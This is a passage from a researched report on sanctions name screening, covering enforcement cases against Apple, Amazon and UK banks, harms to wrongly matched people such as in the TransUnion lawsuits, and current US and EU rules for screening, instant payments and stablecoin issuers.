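Apple's earlier US case involved SIS d.o.o., a Slovenian company that sold apps through the App Store and that OFAC listed in February 2015. Apple screened its developers the same day, but its software failed to match "SIS DOO" in Apple's records with "SIS d.o.o." on the list, according to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019). The address in Apple's records matched the one on the list. OFAC had also listed the company's owner, whose name was in an "account administrator" field that Apple did not screen. Over 54 months, Apple made 47 payments connected with the apps and collected $1,152,868 from customers. It settled for $466,912. Apple then reconfigured the software to handle capitals, spelling variations and national company suffixes, and began to screen the people and banks that receive developers' money.

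OFAC does not name the formula that Apple's software used, but with edit distance, the score depends heavily on how names are prepared before they are compared. "SIS DOO" and "SIS d.o.o." are 40% similar if the comparison is case-sensitive. Capitalizing both raises the score to 70%, which is still below most firms' thresholds, and removing the full stops raises it to 100%.

OFAC (2020) found several faults in Amazon's screening software between 2011 and 2018. The software did not flag orders to "Yalta, Krimea", an address in Crimea, which was then under US sanctions. It also let through orders for Iranian embassies and, in several hundred instances, failed to flag listed people even though their names and addresses were spelled correctly. The orders were mostly for cheap retail goods and came to about $269,000, but OFAC does not say how many there were. Amazon settled for half that amount,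 $134,523. It also built its own screening lists, added automated checks and hired more compliance staff.

KRIMEA and CRIMEA are 83% similar by edit distance, so fuzzy matching with a threshold of 80% would have caught the misspelling. It would have caught Yalta only if the screening list had included the names of Crimean cities. Fuzzy matching would not have fixed the failure to catch correctly spelled names, which a plain text comparison should have caught if it had covered the right fields.

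### Bad review decisions

Bank of Scotland failed to identify a listed person twice, first in its automated sanctions screening and then in a manual review. On 6 February 2023, a British citizen on the UK's Russia sanctions list used a UK passport to open an account at Halifax, part of the bank. According to OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026), the name on the passport differed from the list by two letters in the forename and one in the surname, and had no middle name. The changed letters were common alternatives in converting Russian names, but the sanctions software raised no alert. A separate check against a commercial list of politicians did, because that list included the passport's spelling. A reviewer took up the alert on 20 February and found news reports showing that the customer was a listed person, but wrongly concluded that both the UK and the EU had since removed the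 name. Only the EU had. The bank restricted the account four days later, after investigating a related one. It had processed 24 payments worth £77,383.39. It paid a penalty of £160,000, half of what OFSI would have charged if the bank had not reported itself. The bank has strengthened its controls, according to a summary of its response by the risk-management site CeFPro Connect.

The reviewer's mistake did more damage than the software's error. Of the £76,000 paid into the account, £75,000 arrived between 20 and 24 February, so a correct decision on the first day of the review could have stopped nearly all of it. The bank had no explicit instruction for staff who worked on politician alerts to pass every possible sanctions link to the sanctions team.

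Vanquis Bank, another British lender, correctly identified a sanctioned customer, but late. OFSI had warned the bank that it was about to list one of the bank's customers under counter-terrorism rules, without naming the person. Vanquis flagged a possible match a day after the listing but took eight days to confirm it, according to Duane Morris' *United Kingdom*. In the meantime the customer withdrew £200 and spent £8.99. Mishcon de Reya's *Vanquis Bank* (2025) attributes the breach to a misconfigured screening system, whereas OFSI's bulletin on the case attributes it to the delay in restricting the account. OFSI did not fine the bank but published the breach in its *Report Concerning Breach of Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2025). It told other firms to make sure they can apply new sanctions swiftly and to consider whether they have backup plans for their screening.

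The anonymous cases in the FCA's 2026 findings include similar errors. Analysts at one wholesale bank, under pressure to meet internal targets, skipped a mandatory escalation step and missed a link to the listed owner of some ships. Although this is a single case, it is better evidence that workload leads to wrong clearances than practitioners' opinions are. Staff at a retail bank put a marker on a frozen customer's account but did not cancel the debit card, and a card payment went through. A payment agent with that card on file could have kept making purchases.

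### What a better matching model would fix

| Case | Main fault | Would a better matching model have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Starling | Incomplete list | No. It would have compared customers with the same 39 people |
| Deutsche Bank and Apple's Irish subsidiary | Incomplete list: the owner of Okko was missing | No. Nothing in the data linked Okko to a listed company |
| IMG Academy | No screening | No |
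| Apple, 2019 | Weak matching; poor data, with the owner's name in an unscreened field | Yes, but so would removing punctuation |
| Amazon | Poor data, with details left unchecked; weak matching | Partly. It could have caught "Krimea" |
| Bank of Scotland | Weak matching, then a bad review decision | Yes for the first error |
| Vanquis | Slow review | Perhaps, by confirming the match sooner |

Even where a better model would have helped, the firm usually had a simpler remedy. The name in the Bank of Scotland case was the hardest to match, but the bank already had the passport's spelling in its list of politicians and could have copied it into its sanctions data. A better model would also have helped only if the candidate search had found the entry first, and in Huyut's test even the better search missed some Cyrillic names.

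In the Okko case, a language model would have been most useful for research. Deutsche Bank's vendor overlooked several news articles about the company's sale, and a model that searched the news for changes of ownership might have found them. That is a different task from matching names, so the experiments on matching don't show how well a model would do it.

Seven cases are too few to show how common each fault is. The FCA receives many more reports of suspected breaches, and the most common causes it identifies are deficiencies in screening and alert handling. It does not separate weak matching from outdated lists or gaps in the data, so a bank cannot tell from its findings how much a better model would help.

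### What the records leave out

These records include only breaches that somebody discovered, and few of those become public. OFSI's *Financial sanctions enforcement* lists 18 cases between January 2019 and March 2026, at least two of which concern a failure to answer OFSI's questions. In the United States, OFAC announced 14 settlements and penalties in 2025, according to Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026). By comparison, Amazon alone processes billions of transactions a year. The total value of penalties is also a poor guide to how well firms screen. Sidley's *Five Key Takeaways From 2025 U.S. Sanctions Enforcement* reports that one case against a venture capital firm made up about 81% of OFAC's 2025 total.

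Firms that look for their own faults and report them are probably over-represented in these cases. Apple, Amazon, Deutsche Bank and Bank of Scotland all reported themselves, and authorities reward this. Under new guidance, OFSI takes up to 30% off a penalty for disclosure and co-operation, according to OFSI's *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026). Some faults also come to light by chance. Apple's Irish subsidiary learned who owned Okko only after a third party raised an unrelated concern about the company. Starling's error lasted more than five years, and a bank that had the same error but never checked would not appear in any record.

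False matches almost never appear in enforcement cases, because sanctions authorities penalise firms for paying listed people, not for delaying innocent people's payments. None of the penalty notices described here includes the number of people the firm's software wrongly flagged. When the FCA criticised over-sensitive software in 2023, it was concerned about the strain on staff and the resulting errors, not the delays to customers' payments. A compliance officer who learned only from such documents would find many reasons to lower the match threshold and hardly any to raise it.

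No published case up to early December 2026 appears to involve a payment agent. OFSI describes none of its listed cases that way, and its later penalty against Deutsche Bank concerns payments from 2022. OFAC has published few cases this year. Chambers counted five, and Baker McKenzie (2026) reports another settlement in September. The lack of cases is weak evidence that agents are avoiding forbidden payments, because cases take years to be published. Amazon's last breach came about 21 months before its settlement, and almost four years passed between the Okko payments and the penalties. At that pace, a forbidden payment an agent made in autumn 2026 would probably not become public before mid-2028.

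## Surveys, lawsuits and complaints from people wrongly matched

Penalty notices describe listed people whom a firm failed to stop, so evidence about people stopped by mistake comes mostly from lawsuits, complaints collected by civil rights groups and surveys about banking. Most of it is American, and much of it is over ten years old. It is good evidence of what a false match does to a person, but weak evidence of how often false matches happen.

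### What each party loses

*The OFAC List* (Sinnar, 2007), a report for the legal charity Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights of the San Francisco Bay Area, describes a man near Sacramento who went to his local Western Union agent to collect $50 that a business associate had wired to him. For three days, staff told him they could not find the record. Then an employee said the company was holding the money because he "had a Muslim name". His first and middle names were Mohammed Ali, but his full name was not on any list. To get the $50, he had to supply a copy of his identity card, his Social Security number and his place of birth. Meanwhile, his associate heard that the transfer had failed because the man was on a government watchlist.

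The payee in this case lost three days and possibly some of his associate's trust. He learned the reason because he was standing at the counter, but someone waiting for a bank transfer may see only that the money has not arrived. If Anna's bank had returned her wire, Giorgi Beridze would have lost a booking without knowing that his name was the cause. If an agent paid by card, Anna might not learn the reason either.

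The payer loses time and perhaps the thing she was paying for, and she often can't help clear the alert, just as Anna can't supply Beridze's date of birth. The firm loses staff time. Reviewing 10,000 false alerts would take 2,000 hours at the 12 minutes per case that TikTok Pay's reviewers needed. But waiting several days for a payment usually hurts the customer more than spending 12 minutes on a review hurts the bank.

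### Sandra Cortez at the car dealership

In March 2005, Sandra Cortez, a 60-year-old woman with a very good credit score, went to a Subaru dealership in Colorado to buy a car. The dealer ordered her credit report from TransUnion, one of the three large US credit bureaus, which sell records of people's borrowing to lenders and landlords. The report carried an alert that her name matched one in OFAC's database. The listed woman was Sandra Cortes Quintero, who was born in 1971, whereas Cortez was born in 1944.

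The finance manager had never seen such an alert. He asked Cortez whether she had ever lived outside the United States and said he would have to check with the FBI. She had arrived at about one o'clock and was still waiting at five, while the dealership held her car keys and down payment. That evening, the dealership decided that she was "probably" not the listed woman and sold her the car. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes these events in *Cortez v. Trans Union, LLC* (2010).

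TransUnion had her date of birth on file but sent only her name to Accuity, the company that ran the comparison. TransUnion reported a match whenever two names were similar.

Cortez bought the car but could not get TransUnion to remove the alert. When she phoned, its staff told her there was no alert on her report. She then wrote twice and received a form letter stating that the company could not determine the nature of her request. After a third letter, TransUnion replied that the information she disputed did not appear on her report. That was true only of the version it sent to consumers, which left the alerts out. The alert still appeared when the dealer pulled her report again in June 2005 and when a landlord did so a year later. TransUnion's policy was never to reinvestigate disputes about these alerts.

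Cortez testified that she felt anxiety, fear and embarrassment, and her daughter said she cried, lost weight and needed medication to sleep. A jury awarded her $50,000 in compensation and $750,000 in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $100,000, and the Third Circuit upheld the result in August 2010. The $150,000 total was more than Amazon later paid OFAC over its faulty screening.

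The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy". TransUnion had argued that the act did not cover the alerts, partly because Accuity stored the list data. The court rejected this argument and found that a jury could reasonably expect TransUnion to compare birth dates. It also found that Cortez could recover damages for distress even though she got her car loan.

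### Sergio Ramirez and 8,184 others

TransUnion then began labeling its alerts a "potential match" instead of a "match" and required first and last names to match exactly. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020), stricter matching cut the false-positive rate from about 5% to about 0.5%. If that is a share of the people checked, the software still wrongly flagged about 5,000 people in every million. It would also miss a listed person whose name differed from the list by one letter. TransUnion still did not compare birth dates, and it could not show that any of its alerts had ever been correct.

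In October 2010, OFAC officials wrote to TransUnion that a product without "rudimentary checks to avoid false positive reporting" could harm innocent consumers.

In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez agreed to buy a Nissan at a dealership in California. His credit report carried a sanctions alert naming two men on the sanctions list, Sergio Humberto Ramirez Aguirre, born in 1951, and Sergio Alberto Cedula Ramirez Rivera, born in the 1960s. The same report gave Ramirez's birth year as 1976 and his middle initial as L. The salesman told him he was on a "terrorist list" and refused to check further. Ramirez's wife bought the car in her own name.

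Ramirez called the Treasury, which sent him to TransUnion. Staff there repeatedly told him that his report had no alert. He asked for a copy of his file, which did not mention OFAC. A separate letter followed, saying that his name was a potential match but not how to dispute it. He cancelled a family holiday abroad. TransUnion removed the alert after he wrote to the company on a lawyer's advice.

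Ramirez sued on behalf of the 8,185 people, including himself, who had asked TransUnion for their file between January and July 2011 and received the same two mailings. More people than that must have been wrongly flagged, since the group left out anyone who never asked for a file. The jury awarded each member of the group about $7,300, more than $60 million in all, and the Ninth Circuit reduced the total to about $40 million.

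The case then went to the US Supreme Court, which decided *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* in June 2021 by five votes to four. Under the US Constitution, a federal court can hear a claim for damages only from someone who has suffered a concrete harm. TransUnion had sent the credit reports of 1,853 members of the group to potential creditors during those seven months. The majority held that these people had suffered a harm much like defamation because a business had received a document linking them to terrorists and drug traffickers, even though the alert called them only potential matches.

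The other 6,332 people got nothing. Both sides had agreed that TransUnion did not send their reports to any potential creditor in that seven-month period. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, compared their alerts to a defamatory letter that its author leaves in a desk drawer. The plaintiffs had argued that the lawsuit covered 46 months and that people usually request their credit file shortly before applying for credit, so many of the 6,332 reports had probably gone out in the other months. Kavanaugh called this a serious argument but found the evidence for it too weak.

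Justice Thomas, joined by the Court's three liberal members, dissented. He argued that Congress had given each consumer a personal right to accurate procedures, and that breaking a duty owed to an individual had long been enough for that person to sue.

### What the ruling means for people flagged silently

The majority also observed that the plaintiffs had offered no evidence that the 6,332 knew about the alerts. A person in that position cannot recover damages in federal court for the alert alone. A court can still order a company to change its practice if future harm is imminent and substantial, but someone must first know enough to request the order.

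The same reasoning would probably cover an alert that a bank raises and clears overnight without telling anyone. A held or refused payment is different, because it can cost the payee money, and the Supreme Court said that monetary harms readily qualify as concrete. The payee would still have to find out that a name match caused the hold or refusal, and he would need a law that gives him a claim. The accuracy rule that helped Cortez and Ramirez applies to companies that sell reports on consumers, which a bank checking its own payments normally does not do.

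A later appeals court decision made these claims even harder. The *FCRA Class Action Review* (2025) describes a case in which a prospective tenant complained about an OFAC alert on a screening report. The Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that he had to show that somebody had read and understood the misleading alert, whether or not he lost the home because of it. It is unclear how a plaintiff could meet that test if software rejected the application based on the alert and no person read it.

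It is also unclear how much the litigation changed TransUnion's practice. According to the Ninth Circuit, the company made further software improvements in 2013. But The National Law Review reports that a lawsuit filed in August 2020 by the law firm that had represented Cortez and Ramirez alleged that TransUnion still compared only first and last names. No court had ruled on that allegation at that point.

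### How many people, and which people

Nobody knows how many innocent people sanctions screening has affected in the United States. The Lawyers' Committee asked the Treasury for its complaint records in 2005 and sued for them in 2007. The department replied that it did not track complaints, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Civil Rights Group Sues Treasury for Watch List Records* (2007). A court later ordered the release of some documents. The New York Sun's *Consumers Are Caught In Terror List Tangle* reports that they included emails about consumers whose names were similar to names on the list.

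Sinnar's cases came from the charity's own files and press reports, so they cannot show how common the problem was, but some of the worst treatment followed from very weak matches. Tom Kubbany and his wife had trouble getting a mortgage in California because his middle name, Hassan, was an alias of Saddam Hussein's son. A couple who wanted to buy a treadmill on credit had to wait 72 hours because the husband's first name was Hussein, and the lender's representative explained this to the shop in front of other customers. PayPal blocked the account of Muslim Advocates, a civil rights group, over a possible match with its treasurer's name. The group could not take donations online until the treasurer sent in his identity documents.

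According to Sinnar's report, Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan searched the records of its patients, employees and health care providers and found 6,000 false matches and no real ones. If the insurer checked them all correctly, the underlying rate of real matches among such alerts was very probably below one in 2,000, lower than the lowest rate reported to the European Commission.

Surveys cover banking trouble in general, so they cannot isolate name matches. In 2022 the Institute for Social Policy and Understanding, a US research organisation that studies American Muslims, surveyed the general public, with extra samples of Muslims and Jews. It asked whether people had ever had difficulties with US financial institutions, such as a refused application, a closed account or a payment under investigation. *Banking While Muslim* (Chouhoud, 2023) reports that Muslims were the faith group most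 likely to say yes. The Bridge Initiative's *Report on #BankingWhileMuslim Analyzes Financial Islamophobia* (2023) describes effects including trouble running charities and opening personal accounts, and says some people could not buy cinema tickets through PayPal or Venmo.

The poll is better evidence than collected stories because the pollsters also asked people who had no complaint. But a bank can close an account for many reasons, and a customer who was never given a reason cannot tell the pollster whether a sanctions list was involved.

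About 10% of Muslims in the UK have no current account, compared with 2% of all adults, according to The New Arab's *Are Muslim bank accounts being targeted in the UK?* This gap could reflect differences in income or recent migration as well as wrong matches. In January 2025, the Muslim Charities Forum gave five causes for the closure of Muslim charities' accounts. One was that charity workers had "highly common" names that also appear on terrorist lists. Others included alleged Islamophobia and work in high-risk places such as Syria, according to Newsio's *Muslim charities still being debanked despite Farage furore* (2025). Charities often do not know why a bank closed an account or stopped a payment. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, says its members restrict or close accounts only after careful consideration and to meet regulatory requirements, according to GB News' *Debanking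 crisis*.

The Muslim Council of Britain objects that World-Check, a commercial watchlist, includes British Muslims "without validated evidence of any criminal activity". In such a case, the software may have matched the right person to a faulty list entry, which better name matching would not fix.

### Differences by name origin

False matches are likely to fall unevenly, because software flags only people who resemble someone on the list. In 2006, about a third of the roughly 6,400 names on OFAC's list belonged to people and groups designated as global terrorists, and about another third to drug traffickers. Sinnar observes that most names on the list were, or appeared to be, Muslim, Middle Eastern or Latino. An innocent person named Mohammed Ali or Carlos Sanchez was therefore far more likely to be flagged than one with an English name. Russian is now among the list's most represented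 languages, so a similar collection of complaints today would probably include more Russian names.

None of these surveys, lawsuits or official figures measures how large the difference is in a live system. The FCA's published test results do not cover false alerts. The closest measurement is Liu and Frasincar's comparison of language groups, which used names from Wikipedia rather than those of a bank's customers.

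An overall false-alert rate can hide large differences between groups of customers. Suppose that 2% of a bank's customers raise 40% of its false alerts. On average, they would each raise about 33 times as many as the other customers, even though the bank's total looked ordinary. A regulator could measure such differences by adding fictional customers to its tests, with names from many traditions and none on a watchlist, and counting the alerts for each group.

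Uneven treatment can also come from the people who review the alerts. Sinnar argues that a salesperson may assume a white customer's match is a mistake but be suspicious of an Arab customer's. She cites an experiment in which researchers sent 6,000 invented résumés to temporary employment agencies in California. The agencies responded least often to applicants with Arab or South Asian names, although their qualifications were equal. This hiring bias makes bias in clearing alerts plausible, but it does not show that bank reviewers behave the same way.

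### Remedies and why they often fail

A complaint to the government rarely solves the problem. In August 2006, a senior OFAC compliance officer told the Lawyers' Committee that private companies were responsible for any trouble consumers had. According to Export Law Blog, credit bureaus insisted that merchants had to check whether a customer was really the listed person, while merchants insisted that the bureaus should have done so. TransUnion's contract forbade its customers to turn anyone away solely because of an alert, but this did not protect Ramirez.

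OFAC has a procedure for releasing money a bank has blocked by mistake, as the Third Circuit noted in 2010. It also has one for people who want to come off its sanctions list. Neither is designed for someone whose payment a bank is merely holding, or whom a shop has refused to serve.

Correcting the record works better, at least in theory. US law requires a credit bureau to reinvestigate a disputed item within 30 days and to delete whatever it cannot verify. Cortez disputed her alert four times, but it was still on her file more than a year later, and TransUnion blocked it only after she sued. Ramirez got his removed much faster, with a lawyer's help. In both cases, the correction covered only one company's files. When a bank does its own screening, there may be nothing to correct, because the customer's name and the list entry are both accurate and only the match between them is wrong.

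Proof of identity settles most individual cases if the list entry has details to compare it with. A couple in Phoenix could not complete the purchase of their first home because the husband shared a first and last name with a listed person whose entry gave no date or place of birth. The title company, which handles the transfer of ownership, did not know how to resolve the match and asked the couple for guidance. They contacted numerous federal and state officials without success, and the company relented only after the Lawyers' Committee and a local attorney intervened. At the time, a firm could phone the Treasury to clear a customer in such a case, but OFAC no longer confirms matches.

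People wrongly matched to a listed person have to prove their identity again at the next firm, even if their proof is good. Sinnar found no procedure that let people permanently distinguish themselves from a listed person. A payee may also be asked for a passport by a bank he has never dealt with, and may reasonably suspect fraud.

Lists of already-cleared customers are meant to prevent this repetition, but each firm keeps its own. A note about Beridze at Anna's bank doesn't help him when a guest from another bank pays. A firm must also recheck its old decisions when a list entry or a customer's details change. The exemption has to be narrow, too. After Cortez sued, TransUnion blocked the alert for anyone called Sandra Cortez, which would also have hidden a listed woman of that name. A bank could avoid this by tying the exemption to one account and one list entry.

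A shared list of cleared people would reach further, but the closest precedent was disappointing. The US Transportation Security Administration kept a cleared list for airline passengers it had repeatedly confused with people on its no-fly lists. Passengers could join by sending in their documents, but many who joined still had trouble at the airport, according to Sinnar.

Nobody in the UK has a legal right to a bank account, so a person whose bank closes their account may have no remedy. Belgium, France and Italy guarantee that right, which protects customers from losing access to banking but does not speed up a payment that a bank is holding.

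Lawsuits are slow. The Third Circuit ruled on Cortez's case more than five years after she went to buy the car, and the Supreme Court ruled on Ramirez's case nine years after he sued.

### Is broad matching the price of catching listed people?

When the Lawyers' Committee published its report, the Treasury acknowledged that mistakes happen but defended the list as a way to cut off money for terrorism. "Your success is the attack that didn't happen," its spokeswoman Molly Millerwise said, according to Fox News' *Debate Revived Over Private Use Of Terror Watch Lists*. She conceded that success was hard to measure.

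Part of this defence is sound. The Bank of Scotland case showed that listed people do use ordinary banks, sometimes under a slightly different spelling that exact matching would miss. The lack of real matches at Blue Cross or TransUnion does not prove that screening is useless, because some listed people may avoid firms that screen.

But the defence justifies raising an alert, not acting on it before anyone has checked the other details. TransUnion already had birth dates that ruled out Cortez and Ramirez, and using birth dates would have reduced detection very little. In Huyut's experiment, a simple birth-date rule cleared most of the innocent customers who raised alerts and, on sound test data, no listed ones. Real records are less complete, so the rule would clear fewer innocent customers in practice. Still, TransUnion's many false alerts came mostly from ignoring data, not from the need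 to catch terrorists. Its switch to exact matching was worse for security than using birth dates would have been, because it reduced false alerts by giving up the ability to catch misspelled names.

Sinnar points out that a health insurance policy or a treadmill bought on credit is an unlikely way to finance terrorism. But the law she describes made no exception for small sums, so a firm that skipped screening for such purchases would have taken a legal risk.

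Broad matching is easiest to defend when a payment arrives with little more than a name, as Anna's wire to Beridze did. The need to catch listed people explains why her bank held the wire, but not why Beridze should have to prove the same thing again to the next guest's bank.

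## What current rules require

If Giorgi Beridze had been the listed man, Anna's bank would have had to freeze the $220, report it within 10 business days and keep the records. The law gives the bank much less guidance on how to find out whether he is that man. As of December 2026, no sanctions rule in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires a person to review every alert. An EU regulation will require human intervention in some decisions about customers from July 2027. Data protection law in the EU and the UK already gives people some protection against decisions that software makes alone.

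Compliance departments work from both guidance and binding law, which firms can be penalized for breaking. Departing from guidance is not illegal, but a firm that does so may have to justify its choice to a supervisor after something goes wrong. Both the law and the guidance follow an international standard from the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. Under the standard, countries should freeze the assets of people listed by the UN Security Council "without delay", ideally within hours.

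### The US prohibition and what follows from it

US sanctions apply to citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, to US companies and their foreign branches, and to anyone on US territory. Anna therefore has the same duty as her bank not to pay a listed person. Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, the duty also covers companies in which blocked persons own a combined 50% or more. A company is therefore blocked if one listed person owns 30% of it and another owns 20%, even if the two are unconnected.

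Most programmes rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Its maximum civil penalty is the greater of twice the value of the payment and a fixed sum, which was $377,700 in 2025. Civil liability is strict, so Anna's bank could in principle face that maximum for sending $220 to a listed person by honest mistake. Criminal penalties require a wilful breach.

The likely penalty is far below the legal maximum. For a case that is not "egregious", OFAC's enforcement guidelines, an appendix to its regulations, start from $1,000 if the payment was less than $1,000. If the firm reports itself, they start from half the value of the payment, which would be $110 for Anna's wire. Amazon's settlement, at half the value of its orders, fits this formula. The starting figure rises to the legal maximum if the case is egregious and the firm did not disclose it, and recklessness can help make a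 case egregious. A bank therefore risks a larger penalty for ignoring a fault it knew about than for missing one small match.

According to OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a firm must freeze a listed person's money once it comes into the firm's possession. For example, if a listed person applies for an account and sends an opening deposit, the bank must refuse the account and freeze the deposit.

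The same answers distinguish asking about a payment from ordering one. If a customer asks whether she can send money to Cuba, the bank can reply and has nothing to block, reject or report. If she instructs the bank to pay a blocked person, the bank should freeze the funds. An agent that submits a payment to find out whether it will go through has probably given an instruction, and its user could lose access to the money. OFAC has not explained how the distinction applies to software that sends requests automatically.

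Reports of blocked and rejected payments must include supporting documents such as the payment instructions or an invoice. A firm that still holds blocked property on 30 June must also file an annual report by 30 September. Since March 2025, firms have had to keep sanctions records for ten years, up from five.

These rules do not create a general federal duty to screen. A firm that never compared a name with a list would break no rule until it dealt with a blocked person, although few banks could take that risk. New York does require screening. Part 504 of its financial regulations requires state-supervised banks and money transmitters to run a filtering programme designed to stop payments that OFAC prohibits, and to certify each year that they comply. The programme "may be manual or automated", so the rule does not require a human reviewer.

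### OFAC's guidance on compliance and name matches

OFAC's *A Framework for OFAC Compliance Commitments* (2019) recommends a compliance programme with five parts: management commitment, risk assessment, internal controls, testing and auditing, and training. Adopting the programme is voluntary, but OFAC considers the quality of a firm's compliance programme when it sets a penalty. The framework also lists common causes of past breaches, including screening software that missed alternative spellings, such as "Habana" for Havana.

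OFAC's steps for assessing a name match, which it rewrote in September 2026, are also guidance. The older version had several fixed rules. Unless a firm had other reasons for suspicion, it did not have a valid match if only one of two or more names matched, or if a person's name matched a ship's. A simple program could apply those rules. Under the new version, if only one name matches or the date of birth differs, a firm "may not have a valid match" and must weigh everything it knows.

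Under the new steps, the firm can probably clear an alert that shows few similarities. If the match is exact, or is close and agrees on several details, and nothing contradicts it, the firm should follow its procedures for likely matches. Anna's wire falls between these two cases. OFAC advises firms to gather more information in such cases, but gives no rule for a payee who cannot or will not supply it, so the firm has to make a "risk-based decision" under its own policy.

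Firms could previously share with OFAC the decision whether to block a payment. In its January 2015 answer on alerts, OFAC recommended that firms discuss a payment with the agency before blocking it, unless they had an exact match or other information that the party was a sanctions target. Now that OFAC no longer confirms matches, any mistake in blocking or clearing a payment is the firm's own.

In the same 2015 answer, OFAC called human intervention "critical". This was a recommendation, and the September 2026 steps do not repeat the phrase. The steps suggest that staff escalate unclear cases to a supervisor or the compliance department, which assumes that people review the alerts. But they do not forbid a firm from letting software clear an alert.

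Firms should, however, keep complete and accurate records of how they investigated each possible match and what information they relied on, and OFAC can demand to see them. This could be awkward for a bank that uses a language model, because its records might contain written evidence against its own decision. In Huyut's experiment, one model judged a customer's name and date of birth compatible with the listed person's and then cleared the alert.

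As of early December 2026, OFAC appears to have issued nothing specific to AI agents that make payments or review alerts. The closest is its 2022 guidance on instant payments, which encourages banks to use AI screening tools where their risk assessment supports it, but this covers only software on the bank's side. A payment that an agent starts falls under the same rules as one a person enters.

### Banks along the payment route

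Sanctions can stop a payment even if neither the payer nor the payee is listed. Banks with no direct link send money through correspondent accounts, which are accounts one bank holds at another. A dollar wire from Chicago to Tbilisi usually passes through at least one such account in the United States.

On 5 October 2026, OFAC issued a notice warning foreign banks that they risk sanctions if they continue to do business with Iran or its financial sector. According to OFAC, if a foreign bank knowingly engages in sanctioned activities, the Treasury can impose strict conditions on the bank's US correspondent accounts or prohibit them altogether. It publishes the conditions in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette, and adds banks whose accounts are prohibited to the CAPTA List.

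PYMNTS's *OFAC Warning Shows CFOs Sanctions Risk Can Hide in the Payment Route* (2026), a trade press article published two days later, warns companies that losing a correspondent bank can disrupt payments to a supplier with no sanctions problem of its own. Anna's wire could fail, for example, because Beridze's bank receives its dollars through an institution that has lost its US accounts. A copy of Beridze's identity card would not help, because nobody would have mistaken him for someone else. The remedy would be to send the payment by a different route, but an agent that saw only a failed payment could not tell this problem from a name match.

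The notice adds no duty to check customers or payees. It matters to screening mainly because it concerns banks, and a firm that checks only the SDN List would miss a bank that appears only on the CAPTA List.

### Stablecoins and the GENIUS Act

Some payment agents can spend stablecoins, which are digital tokens that the issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount of money, usually one dollar. US rules for stablecoins are still incomplete. The GENIUS Act of July 2025 created a federal framework for companies that issue payment stablecoins. It treats these issuers as financial institutions under the main US anti-money-laundering law and requires them to have an effective sanctions compliance programme and the technical ability to freeze or reject unlawful transactions.

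The GENIUS Act takes effect on 18 January 2027, but regulators missed their 18 July 2026 deadline for final rules, according to The Block's *US regulators miss GENIUS Act's one-year deadline for final stablecoin rules* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has since issued its own final rule. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) reports that the OCC left money laundering and sanctions to a separate rulemaking with the Treasury.

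In April 2026, OFAC and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that fights money laundering, jointly proposed anti-money-laundering and sanctions rules for stablecoin issuers in *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026). The proposal would, for the first time, require a specific category of US person to maintain a sanctions compliance programme, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*. Business Law Today's *From Money Transmitters to PPSIs* (2026) adds that it would be the first federal regulation to define an "effective" programme. An issuer that lacked a required element could face a penalty for that alone. Much of what OFAC recommends to banks would become legally binding on stablecoin issuers.

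The proposed customer identification rules would generally cover only people who deal directly with the issuer, for instance by buying coins from it or redeeming them. If Anna's agent paid Beridze in stablecoins that she had bought on an exchange, the issuer would probably not have to identify either of them. The issuer would still have to obey sanctions law, as every US company does.

The programme requirements would start 12 months after the final rule appears, according to Mondaq's *Implementing the GENIUS Act*, so even a rule published in December 2026 would not apply until December 2027, almost a year after the act takes effect. Until then, issuers have the act's general wording and OFAC's existing guidance to work from.

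### European Union sanctions law

EU sanctions regulations apply directly in every member state. They require everyone within the EU's jurisdiction to freeze the funds of listed persons and not to make money available to them, directly or indirectly. National authorities enforce the regulations.

EU law is more forgiving of honest mistakes than US law. Under Article 10 of Regulation 269/2014, one of the main EU sanctions regulations on Russia, a firm is not liable if it did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that its actions would breach the sanctions. The article also protects a firm that freezes money in good faith, unless the firm was negligent. A person whose money a bank wrongly froze could therefore win compensation by proving negligence, for example by showing that the bank already held a birth date that ruled out a match. The article concerns frozen or withheld funds,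 so a court might treat a delayed payment differently.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which co-ordinates banking supervision in the EU, published two sets of guidelines on sanctions controls in November 2024, and they have applied since 30 December 2025. One set covers financial institutions in general, and the other describes how payment and cryptocurrency firms should screen. EU law requires firms and supervisors to make every effort to comply with the guidelines, although they do not bind firms as a regulation does.

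The EBA's screening guidelines cover most of the weaknesses that the FCA's tests found in British firms. The EBA expects a firm to know which lists its software uses, keep them current, and decide which data fields to check. The firm should screen customers at sign-up and again when a list or a customer's details change, and it should screen transfers before completing them, subject to the special rule for instant payments. The EBA also warns against settings so sensitive that they produce many false matches and against settings that let listed people through. Firms should analyse alerts properly, but the guidelines do not appear to require a person to look at each one.

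### Instant payments: two opposite approaches

An instant payment leaves no time to investigate a name. The EU and the United States have responded in nearly opposite ways.

The EU's Instant Payments Regulation (Regulation 2024/886) replaced checks for EU financial sanctions during instant euro transfers with regular checks of customers. Since 9 January 2025, payment firms that offer these transfers have had to check whether any of their own customers are subject to those sanctions at least once every calendar day, and immediately after any new or amended sanctions take effect. While an instant transfer is under way, the two firms involved must not check the payer or the payee against those sanctions again. Firms that break these rules can be fined, and member states must set the maximum fine for companies at no less than 10% of annual turnover.

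Suppose Anna banked in Lisbon and Beridze's guest house had an account in Vienna. If she sent the deposit as an instant transfer, her bank would not compare his name with the EU list. His Austrian bank would already have checked it that day, with his date of birth and identity documents on file. If his name resembled a listed one, it might still raise an alert there, but his bank could resolve it once. Under payment screening, each guest's payment might raise a new alert.

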